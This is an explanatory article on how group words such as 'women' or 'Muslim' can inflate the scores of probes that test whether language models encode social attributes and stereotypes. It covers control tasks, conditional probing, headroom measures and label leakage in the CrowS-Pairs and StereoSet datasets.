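# Lexical controls in probing studies of social attributes

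## How a probe works and how a group word can give it the answer

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. If the probe predicts well, researchers commonly conclude that the model encodes the property. Many have applied this method to social attributes: the group a text mentions, a stereotype it expresses, or the demographic group of its writer. These texts often contain group words, words or phrases such as "women", "Muslim" or "elderly" that name or directly identify a social group. If a group word appears mostly under one label, a probe can score well by detecting that word, and its score is then much weaker evidence that the model encodes the attribute. Lexical controls are experiments that measure or remove what individual words contribute to a probe's score.

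### Hidden states, layers and pooling

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly through attention, which mixes in information from other positions in the text. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examines five models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. In each model, a sentence of 20 tokens yields 640 hidden states.

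In most chat models, attention runs only from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states this property formally. Only the last token's state can draw on the whole sentence, which is why Cheng and colleagues use it to represent the sentence.

Most probes of social attributes need one vector per text, and reducing a text's hidden states to one vector is called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final state, h_T. Mean pooling averages all T states, giving (h_1 + … + h_T)/T. Max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate across the states. The choice affects how a group word reaches the probe. Mean pooling includes the state at the position of "women" directly in the average, with weight 1/T. With last-token pooling, the probe can detect an earlier "women" only if attention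 has carried some information about it to h_T.

There is no settled best choice among last-token reading, max pooling and the mean. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports lower scores with max pooling than with last-token reading, but the probe's direction was fitted on last-token states, so the drop shows only that such a direction transfers poorly to other tokens. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports slightly better classification from max pooling than from the mean in two small models.

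### Training and scoring a probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the pooled vector h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b until p is high for texts that have the label and low for texts that do not. The language model stays fixed. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) and hold back part of the data, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training texts by chance.

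Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used this method to look for a chatbot's internal representation of its user. They generated 13,900 synthetic conversations by having language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They appended "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation and took the hidden state at the last token, which is 5,120 numbers in the model they studied, LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained separate probes at every layer on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. Probes at the best layers reached 98% accuracy for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

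Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the label higher than a random text without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Some studies instead report macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms within each class, then averages across classes.

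These numbers mean little without a comparison. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked a large model, Kimi K2.6, to name users' ethnicity from their conversations. The model's F1 score was 68.4, far above the 25.0 from random guessing but below the 73.2 from always naming the most common group. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, extends the point to text, arguing that a probe's score should be compared with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already reach. The headroom is the distance from that floor to the best achievable score.

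### What "the model encodes a social attribute" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three claims, and a group word plays a different part in each.

**The model registers which group a text mentions.** A probe that separates sentences about Muslims from sentences about Christians by detecting the word "Muslim" supports this claim, because the claim is about the mention itself. Removing the word would remove what is being studied. The claim is also modest, since it should be true of any system that processes words.

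**The model represents that a sentence is stereotypical.** A group word is only one part of a stereotype. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) draws on a sociolinguistic framework in which a stereotype joins a category label to an associated behaviour or trait. In "Women can't drive in the rain", the label is "Women" and the associated content is "can't drive in the rain". Under the paper's scheme, a sentence needs both parts to count as stereotypical. The choice of label also matters, because "ladies" and "feminists" both refer to women but call up different expectations. A probe that detects only "women" therefore misses the stereotype, but deleting the word removes part of it. *StereoDetect* (2025) has a separate category for neutral sentences that mention a social group.

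*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) took question-answering items whose context states the facts and appended either the correct answer or the stereotype-consistent one. It then trained a logistic regression on the mean-pooled hidden states to tell the two versions apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, macro-F1 averaged over six social categories and four languages peaked at 0.845 at layer 15. In one item, a grandson struggles with a phone app while ignoring his grandfather's advice, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is "grandson" and the stereotype-consistent one is "grandfather", so the two texts differ in one group word. How much that word alone would help the probe depends on how often "grandfather" recurs among the stereotype-consistent answers. Probes trained on shuffled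 labels stayed at chance, but shuffling also breaks the link between group words and labels, so this check cannot show whether the original score depended on group words.

When a probe tests whether a model infers the writer's group, a group word can give it the answer. If a user writes "as a Muslim woman, I…", the text already states the group, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person speaking and the person addressed. This distinction matters because a woman can write a man's biography, and a probe for the writer's gender that relies on "he" will get that text wrong.

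Chen and colleagues report 96% accuracy for their education probe, but this figure calls for some caution. When they asked GPT-4 to check the synthetic conversations, it could not reliably determine a user's education unless the chat stated it outright. The probe may therefore have relied on explicit statements, or on regularities in how the role-playing models wrote for each level of schooling.

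However, writing style can be easier for a linear probe to detect than a word that gives the attribute away, such as a name. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), logistic regression recovered the dialect of a message with 99% accuracy, but recovered the gender of the name at the end of the message with at most 72%.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences and annotators have labelled half of them as stereotypical. Group A appears by name in 80% of the stereotypical sentences and in 20% of the rest.

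| | Names group A | Does not name group A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not stereotypical | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The rule "A means stereotype" classifies a sentence as stereotypical if it names A and as not stereotypical otherwise. It is right on 800 sentences (400 + 400), an accuracy of 80%. Its AUC is also 0.80, with ties counted as half.

Knowing whether a sentence names A removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about its label. Before anyone reads the sentence, the two labels are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sentence names A, the odds are 80 to 20, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. If it does not name A, the odds are reversed and the remaining uncertainty is the same.

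A logistic regression needs only one feature to reproduce the rule. Let x be 1 when the sentence names A and 0 when it does not. Training would settle near b = −1.39 and w = 2.77, which gives p = 0.8 for sentences that name A and p = 0.2 for the others. The rest of the sentence, including any description of A, does not affect p.

Masking the group words replaces every group's name with the same neutral placeholder. No sentence then contains A, so the rule labels all 1,000 sentences not stereotypical. It is right on 500 of them, so its accuracy drops to 50%.

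A probe that scored 85% on the original sentences would be well above chance but only five points above the one-word rule. Even a probe that matched the rule's 80% might not be following it, because two classifiers can reach the same score by getting different sentences right.

### Why a linear probe can follow such a rule

A linear probe can use A's name only if the name shifts the hidden state in a fairly consistent direction. There is good evidence that individual words do this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the word's hidden state in ELMo, an early language model. Because the labels were random, the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its label. It reached 71.2% accuracy on held-out sentences, compared with 97.2%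 for real parts of speech. The rule in the worked example is far easier to learn because it involves only one name and two labels.

ELMo is old, and a probe may read any layer of a modern model, so it matters how deep into a modern model word identity stays readable. Li and Subramani (2025) measured this in 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") from the hidden state at the word's own position. The table gives their English accuracies for some of these models, from the lookup vectors (0% depth) to the last layer (100%).

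| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| BERT-Base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Probes recover the word less accurately at deeper layers in every case, but the size of the drop varies widely. It is largest in DeBERTa and BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. In the larger left-to-right models, probes still recover the word from the last layer about three times in four. The drop also varies by language. Averaged over models, accuracy in Turkish fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

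Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's test, which gives each word form a random label. They report the difference in accuracy between the real and random tasks. Subtracting this from the real-task accuracy gives a random-task accuracy of about 0.63 at the last layer of Llama-3-8B and about 0.26 at the last layer of DeBERTa. This implies that much of the probe's success is memorisation of words, which is a problem for a study of word meaning. It is also direct evidence that a linear probe can still learn an arbitrary word-to-label rule from the last layer of a modern model.

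These averages probably understate the problem for group words. Rare words caused most of the errors, and "women" is not rare. A probe that follows the rule also only has to detect a handful of words, whereas Li and Subramani's had to identify the right one from a large vocabulary. But they found word identity much harder to read from the output of attention alone, with accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle layers, so studies that probe attention heads may be less affected.

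Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Their probe's task was to recover the exact token by mapping its hidden state back towards the model's lookup vectors. Token identity was highly readable in the earliest layers and least readable around the middle. It became partly readable again in later layers, then less so near the end. They present this as correcting the idea that readability declines smoothly. Li and Subramani's figures for Gemma and Qwen already show the same dip and recovery, so the two studies largely agree on recent left-to-right models.

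Probing results from the middle layers may still reflect word effects. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" with a differently worded paraphrase and with a near-copy in which the boxes are closed. A representation of meaning should place the original closer to the paraphrase than to the near-copy. The models failed this test most often in the middle layers, where linear probes were least able to identify tokens, so shared wording still shaped the hidden states there.

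The hidden states also retain the words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under standard training, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, with the last token's state preserving the entire input. The input is therefore recoverable in principle, but a linear probe can use only the information that lies along a consistent direction. The layer measurements are the better guide to that information.

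Both layer studies read each word at its own position, whereas a last-token probe has to detect it from a later one. Chen and colleagues read every conversation at the final word of the same appended sentence. Before the first layer, the vector at that position is identical for all users who share a prompt, so a probe there can do no better than chance. Accuracy has to rise as attention brings in material from the conversation. Chen and colleagues take this rise with depth as a sign that their probes were not simply picking up information from the raw conversation, but accuracy would rise in the same way if attention brought in the word "grandmother".

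## What theory says a probe score can show beyond the words

A probe's score reflects both what the model has computed and what the words reveal on their own. Mutual information, the basic measure in information theory, cannot separate the two, because by this measure hidden states never contain more information about a label than the text does. Later methods instead compare how easily a simple classifier can extract the label from the hidden states and from the words.

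### Hidden states hold no more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat a probe as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and hidden states R, it is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden states, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal probe has used them. In the worked example above, the mutual information between group A's name and the label was 0.28 bits. A real probe does worse than an ideal one, so it gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the label. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

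Processing data cannot add information about another variable (the data-processing inequality). A model computes its hidden states R from the text S, so I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S), where Y is the social attribute. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, the computation is reversible and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues regard this assumption as mild, and the 2025 proof that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states supports it for left-to-right models. Pooling the hidden states can lose some of this information.

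Mutual information therefore cannot show whether a model represents stereotypes. Suppose someone assigned every sentence a unique random vector. A perfect probe could identify each sentence from its vector and recover its label, so the vectors would hold as much information about stereotypes as the hidden states of the best language model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that researchers can learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

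They also compared how well a multilingual version of BERT and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, predict parts of speech. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits, so word identity alone accounted for about 89% of it. BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.23 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In several others it did worse, which would be impossible with an ideal probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from finite data, and they urge the field to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

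### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. Their example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode it, but to anyone else it is useless. They therefore fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss any member of V can achieve:

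H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)].

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label after seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting with no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. Decoding a coded message does this, and a language model may too when it turns a string of words into hidden states from which a linear classifier can predict a label.

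This definition makes the comparison between words and hidden states meaningful. A researcher can train one linear classifier on word counts and another on hidden states. If the second predicts the label better, the model has made the label easier for a linear classifier to extract. The random vectors from the earlier example would fail this test because a linear classifier could not use them to label new sentences.

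The result depends on V, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Pimentel and colleagues favour powerful probes for estimating mutual information, though they grant that simple ones may reveal how the information is structured. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that mutual information was never the goal of probing, and they treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction differently, by counting the bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. Labels that take more effort to extract require more bits.

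None of these measures removes the group-word confound. The rule "A means stereotype" is linear, uses one feature and can be learned from few examples. It gives a linear classifier the same 0.28 bits whether the name comes from the word counts or the hidden states. Measuring ease of extraction therefore favours this shortcut, and researchers still need an experiment to determine what the hidden states add to the words.

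### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed their random-label test, which they call a control task, for a related problem: a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of reading it from the model. The control task uses the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real one, and each word keeps its random label wherever it appears. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

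selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Selectivity is therefore a good reason to prefer simple probes.

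Many researchers think a probe score can show more than the words do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, take high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses random labels to test whether word identity explains a probe's success, on the grounds that a probe relying only on word identity would fit random labels as well as real ones.

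Real labels are usually easier to memorise than random ones, contrary to what that reasoning assumes. Nouns tend to have similar fixed word vectors, so a probe can learn real parts of speech from those vectors without memorising each word. The results of Hewitt and Liang and of Pimentel and colleagues fit this account. A linear probe had a selectivity of 26 points on parts of speech, even though word identity almost determines them. Hewitt and Liang suggest that their probes used word identity, especially on ELMo's first layer.

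The problem is worse with group words because there are so few of them. Take the 1,000 sentences from the worked example, and suppose that those that do not name group A all name group B. A researcher could randomise the labels by shuffling them across sentences, as Tumurchuluun and colleagues did, or by giving each group name a random label, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's design. The table shows the accuracy a linear probe would reach with each set of labels.

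| What a linear probe can read from the hidden states | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Random label per group name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's name | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| The group's name and the stereotype | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With shuffled labels, the first model, whose hidden states carry only the name, has a selectivity of 30 points, which looks like a success even though all 30 points come from the shortcut. With a random label per name, selectivity is −20 points for the first model and 0 for the second, which appears to fail even though it represents the stereotype perfectly. Both controls test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Because they replace the real labels, they can't show whether those labels follow the group word, which is the confound.

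Selectivity is also hard to compare across models. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran the part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for logistic regression and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a small neural network. Control accuracy therefore depends not only on the probe but also on how easily it can recognise words in a model's hidden states.

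*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure at every stage of training, because a linear probe could recover word identity more easily than structure. It also found that selectivity on tasks about word sequences exceeded the probe's own score, because the control probe had to predict sequences it had never seen and did worse than a constant guess.

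A better design adds a second control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, requires both a random-label task and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of texts. Only the surface classifier addresses the group-word confound, because it uses the real labels.

### Measuring what the hidden states add

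Hewitt and colleagues point out that subtracting a words-only classifier's score from the probe's, which they call baselined probing, can hide information that the hidden states contain and the words lack. Hidden states may also lose some of what the words reveal, and that loss lowers the difference between the two scores.

Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both classifiers. If B is the baseline and φ(X) the hidden state, the result is

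Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Perf is any measure of performance, and the square brackets mean that the probe receives both vectors joined end to end. In the second term, zeros replace the hidden state. Because the first probe already has B, the hidden state only needs to add what B lacks.

Suppose, as before, that a group's name matches the stereotype label in 80% of sentences. Suppose also that the hidden states have lost the name but carry a different cue, such as the tone of the description, which matches the label in 75%. The two cues' errors are independent within each class.

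| Input to a logistic regression | Accuracy | Usable information | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.80 |
| Hidden state only | 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.75 |
| Both | 80% | 0.40 bits | 0.88 |

Baselined probing gives −5 points of accuracy, or −0.09 bits, which suggests that the hidden states add nothing. Conditional probing gives a gain of 0.12 bits but no gain in accuracy. When the cues disagree, the more likely label is still the one the name indicates, so the extra cue changes the probe's confidence but none of its decisions. Studies that condition on group words should therefore report log loss or AUC alongside accuracy.

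Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, with fixed word vectors as the baseline. Under baselined probing, ELMo's second layer held less part-of-speech information than its first (0.16 against 0.20 bits). Conditional probing halved the gap (0.20 against 0.22), so about half of the apparent loss came from the second layer retaining less information about word identity. For sentiment, the only one of their five labels that describes a whole sentence, conditioning changed almost nothing. Researchers therefore have to run the correction to learn how much it changes their results.

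For a social attribute, what a positive result shows depends on the baseline B. If B records only which group words a sentence contains, a positive result shows that the hidden states contain information about the attribute beyond those words. That information could still come from another word, such as "hijab" or "pension". A baseline that counts every word rules out more of these explanations, but it still leaves out word order and combinations of words.

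### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A conditional gain of five points means little without knowing how large it could have been. Garg adds that reference point. The method starts by declaring some restricted information O, such as the group words or the word counts, and comparing it with the full input I. For a numerical target T, the floor and ceiling are the shares of T's variance that the best possible predictions from O and from I explain:

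floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. For labels such as "stereotypical", Garg uses accuracy in place of explained variance. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the worked example, the one-word rule is 80% accurate, so the floor is 0.80. The probe scores 0.85 and the ceiling is 1, so U = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The probe achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over using the group's name alone.

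Both reference points are estimates, and U is sensitive to them. If annotators disagree so often that no reader could exceed 0.90, the same probe has U = 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50. If instead a classifier using all the words reaches 0.84, the floor rises and U drops to 0.01 / 0.16, or about 0.06. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 when it cannot be estimated, which can only lower a positive U. A weak text classifier leaves the floor too low, which inflates U. Garg recommends declaring O before looking at any probe scores and, where there is no single right choice, reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines.

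This method appears to contradict the data-processing argument. If O contains detailed counts of a text's words and letter sequences, it may hold as much information as the text itself, in which case an ideal reader would have no headroom. Garg answers that this kind of floor measures what a classifier can learn from O using only the probe's training data. The headroom is what the model can add from its own training or computation. In practice, the floor therefore measures usable information.

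Hidden states can add information even when a probe on them scores below the floor. In the previous table, the probe scores 75% against a floor of 80%, so U = −0.25, even though the hidden states add 0.12 bits to the name. Garg therefore also defines a conditional version of U, which uses the score of a probe that receives both O and the hidden state. With ideal predictors, the ordinary U can understate what a model adds beyond O but cannot overstate it.

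Garg's experiments on small transformers show why the ceiling matters. The models learned to combine the results of simulated studies without being told how much the true effects varied between studies. When Garg moved them to noisier data, the conditional gain for one target fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the new data contained less to find, not because the representation had deteriorated. The estimated headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the conditional version of U stayed at 0.95. A researcher who compares probes on two stereotype datasets could see a similar difference in gain if one dataset offers more headroom.

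#### How headroom disappears

Garg treats the target as a function of O and a hidden variable Z, which a model has to infer from additional evidence X. For stereotypes, O could be the group words, X the rest of the sentence, and Z what the sentence implies about the group.

**Weak target sensitivity.** The target hardly depends on Z once O is known, so the floor rises to meet the ceiling. If 98% of stereotypical sentences named group A and only 2% of the others did, the name alone would score 98%. A model could represent stereotypes perfectly and have almost no room to show it. Formally, if L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z,

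headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T).

**Weak identification.** The text reveals little about Z beyond what O already contains, so the ceiling falls to meet the floor. A probe for a writer's gender faces this problem when the messages are short and neutral, because no reader could tell. If M is the most that T can vary with Z, and MI is mutual information measured in nats (natural units, each about 1.44 bits),

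headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)).

A dataset with weak target sensitivity needs labels that depend less on the group words, while one with weak identification needs more informative texts. Exact calculation showed that weak identification was the main problem in Garg's experiment, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09.

U becomes unstable when headroom is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. With a ceiling of 1, one extra percentage point of probe accuracy raises U by 0.05 if the floor is 0.80 and by 0.33 if the floor is 0.97. On 1,000 test sentences, a probe with 97% accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, which is 0.18 on the scale of U at the higher floor. Garg therefore compares raw scores instead for Chen and colleagues' user-attribute probes, where the text-only floors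 were 0.92 to 0.98.

### Four sentences that masking cannot test

Even if group words can inflate a probe's score, researchers don't need to remove them before claiming that a model represents a stereotype, as the small example below shows. Its labels follow common Western gender stereotypes.

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Women are bad at maths | Stereotypical |
| Men are bad at maths | Anti-stereotypical |
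| Men are bad at listening | Stereotypical |
| Women are bad at listening | Anti-stereotypical |

Each word appears equally often under both labels, so no single word predicts the label. The best logistic regression on word counts therefore sets every weight to zero and gives each sentence a probability of 0.5. No set of weights could classify all four sentences correctly. The two stereotypical sentences together contain exactly the same words as the two anti-stereotypical ones, so the two pairs must have equal total scores, but a correct classifier would need to give the stereotypical pair a higher total.

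Suppose a model represents these stereotypes perfectly and a linear probe on its hidden states labels all four sentences correctly. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, U = 1. Masking the group word turns the first two sentences into "[group] are bad at maths" and the last two into "[group] are bad at listening". Each masked sentence appears once under each label. Identical texts produce identical hidden states, so any probe must give both copies the same label and get one wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, however good the model is.

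In the earlier example, masking also reduced the one-word rule's accuracy to 50%. The same fall to chance can therefore come from a probe that detects only the group's name or from one that detects the stereotype perfectly. The name provided 0.28 bits on its own in that example. In the four sentences, the group word and the topic each provide 0 bits alone but the full bit together. Masking removes both the shortcut and this combined information. A fall in accuracy after masking shows that the probe depended on the group word, as a probe for a stereotype about a named group should.

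A fully balanced dataset may not need masking, since its design already prevents single group words from predicting the label. But a text-only classifier that can use combinations of words could still succeed on it by memorising the four pairings of group and topic. To rule this out, the researcher can test the probe on topics absent from its training data, such as driving or cooking, where memorised pairings would not help but a model's knowledge of stereotypes might.

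A linear probe could also succeed because the model happens to encode the right combination of words without connecting it to stereotypes. The stereotypical sentences among the four contain exactly one of the words "women" and "listening", a relation called exclusive or (XOR). *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports an observation by Marks that such combinations of features are commonly readable from language models. In the paper's own toy model, a linear readout could recover the combination but needed much larger weights than for a single feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to use the single feature whenever both fit the training data. If the training set contained only the two maths sentences, "women" alone would fit the labels, and a probe that learned this rule would misclassify both listening sentences.

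Many researchers use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the word or phrase under study, but a single word can still predict the label across these pairs. Suppose a dataset pairs "women are bad at maths" with "men are bad at maths", and "women are bad at driving" with "men are bad at driving". Neither topic predicts the label, but "women" appears in every stereotypical sentence and no anti-stereotypical one, so a rule that checks only for that word scores 100%. To prevent this, each group has to appear equally often in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences across the whole dataset, in addition to the matching within each pair.

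## Group words and labels in stereotype datasets, and the probes trained on them

In CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set of minimal pairs, one kind of group appears mostly in the more stereotypical sentence, so the group words can predict the label. StereoSet, the other standard dataset, mostly balances its group words, but the words that describe the group can still predict the label. A probe trained on either dataset can therefore score well without representing stereotypes, and each dataset needs a different lexical control.

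### CrowS-Pairs: the group word changes with the label

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built *CrowS-Pairs* by asking US crowdworkers to write a sentence about a historically disadvantaged group. The workers then copied the sentence, changing only the words that identify the group, to describe an advantaged group. One pair reads "People who live in [trailer parks/mansions] are alcoholics." Other workers checked the original 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained.

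In 1,290 pairs, the first sentence expresses a stereotype about the disadvantaged group, so it is the more stereotypical one. In the other 218, the first sentence violates a stereotype, so the sentence about the advantaged group is more stereotypical. A rule that always picks the sentence about the disadvantaged group is right for 1,290 of 1,508 pairs, or 85.5%. Knowing whether a sentence is about a disadvantaged group removes 0.40 bits of uncertainty about its label, compared with 0.28 bits in the worked example. These figures include 23 pairs that Nangia and colleagues found were not well formed, such as "Women are not hunters" with "Men are hunters".

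The shortcut is much stronger in some categories than in others. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of stereotype-expressing pairs in several categories, and the last column is derived from those shares.

| Category | Pairs | Share in which the rule is right | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 60 | 95.0% | 0.71 bits |
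| Religion | 105 | 94.3% | 0.68 bits |
| Race or colour | 516 | 91.7% | 0.59 bits |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 82.5% | 0.33 bits |
| Gender | 262 | 60.7% | 0.03 bits |
| All nine categories | 1,508 | 85.5% | 0.40 bits |

Zhang and colleagues suggest the high rates may reflect biased annotators. A simpler explanation is that workers could choose whether to express or violate a stereotype, and most chose to express one. Either way, a probe has a strong shortcut when trained on the religion pairs and almost none when trained on the gender pairs.

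Keeping equal numbers of the two kinds of pair would remove the shortcut but leave only 436 of the 1,508 pairs. Doing this within each category would leave 206 gender pairs, 86 race pairs, 12 religion pairs and 6 disability pairs. Only gender, where the problem is smallest, would still have enough data to train a probe with thousands of weights.

A word-count classifier may underestimate this shortcut because it has to learn separately that each word refers to a disadvantaged group. Many pairs identify the group only by a first name, and most of these names are rare, although "Jamal" appears 17 times because the instructions used it as an example. A language model may give such names similar hidden states. If so, a probe could apply the rule to names that weren't in its training data, without detecting any stereotype.

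Masking the group words does not help either, because it makes the two sentences in a well-formed pair identical. Every probe then falls to 50% accuracy, as with the four sentences about maths and listening.

Nangia and colleagues designed the dataset to test masked language models, which predict missing words from the text on both sides, not to train probes. Their method hides each shared word in turn, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives those words, and compares the totals for the two sentences. The group words always stay visible, so a sentence cannot score higher merely because it contains a more common name. A model without stereotypes should give the more stereotypical sentence the higher total in 50% of pairs. BERT did so in 60.5%, RoBERTa in 64.1% and ALBERT in 67.0%.

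The type of group may still affect these scores. RoBERTa preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 66.3% of the pairs that express a stereotype, but in only 51.4% of those that violate one. A tendency to favor sentences about disadvantaged groups, whatever their content, would raise the first figure and lower the second. Averaging the two figures cancels any such tendency and lowers RoBERTa's overall score from 64.1% to 58.9%. The gap could also arise because sentences that violate a stereotype test the model's associations less directly.

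### StereoSet: the attribute word changes with the label

StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy published in 2021, covers gender, profession, race and religion. In its "intrasentence" items, the group stays the same and a word that describes it changes. Nangia and colleagues quote one such item: "My mother is very [overbearing/accomplished]". "Mother" appears once under each label, so on its own it gives no information about whether the sentence is stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. The label leaks instead through the attribute words, "overbearing" and "accomplished".

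Attribute words can predict the label because the stereotypical ones tend to be more negative. In a sample of 1,000 StereoSet items, Zhang and colleagues found that automatic classifiers rated stereotypical sentences as more toxic and less positive than the rest. Ma, Scheible and colleagues also object that existing datasets often conflate stereotypes with negative sentiment (*Deciphering Stereotypes in Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2023). A probe that detects only unpleasant words and ignores the group would therefore do better than chance on StereoSet.

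This probe could still score well with the group words masked, because the attribute words give the label away. "The Hispanic is usually dirty" becomes "The [group] is usually dirty", which still contains "dirty". A high score after masking would look like evidence that the model represents stereotypes, even though the probe never needed the group word. An appropriate control for StereoSet has to address the attribute words, for example with a classifier trained on them alone.

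Each item also has a third, unrelated option, which for this sentence is "paper". That word makes the sentence nonsense, so a probe trained to separate all three labels can gain accuracy by detecting whether a sentence makes sense. Its overall score is then a weaker measure of stereotype information than a score on the first two labels alone.

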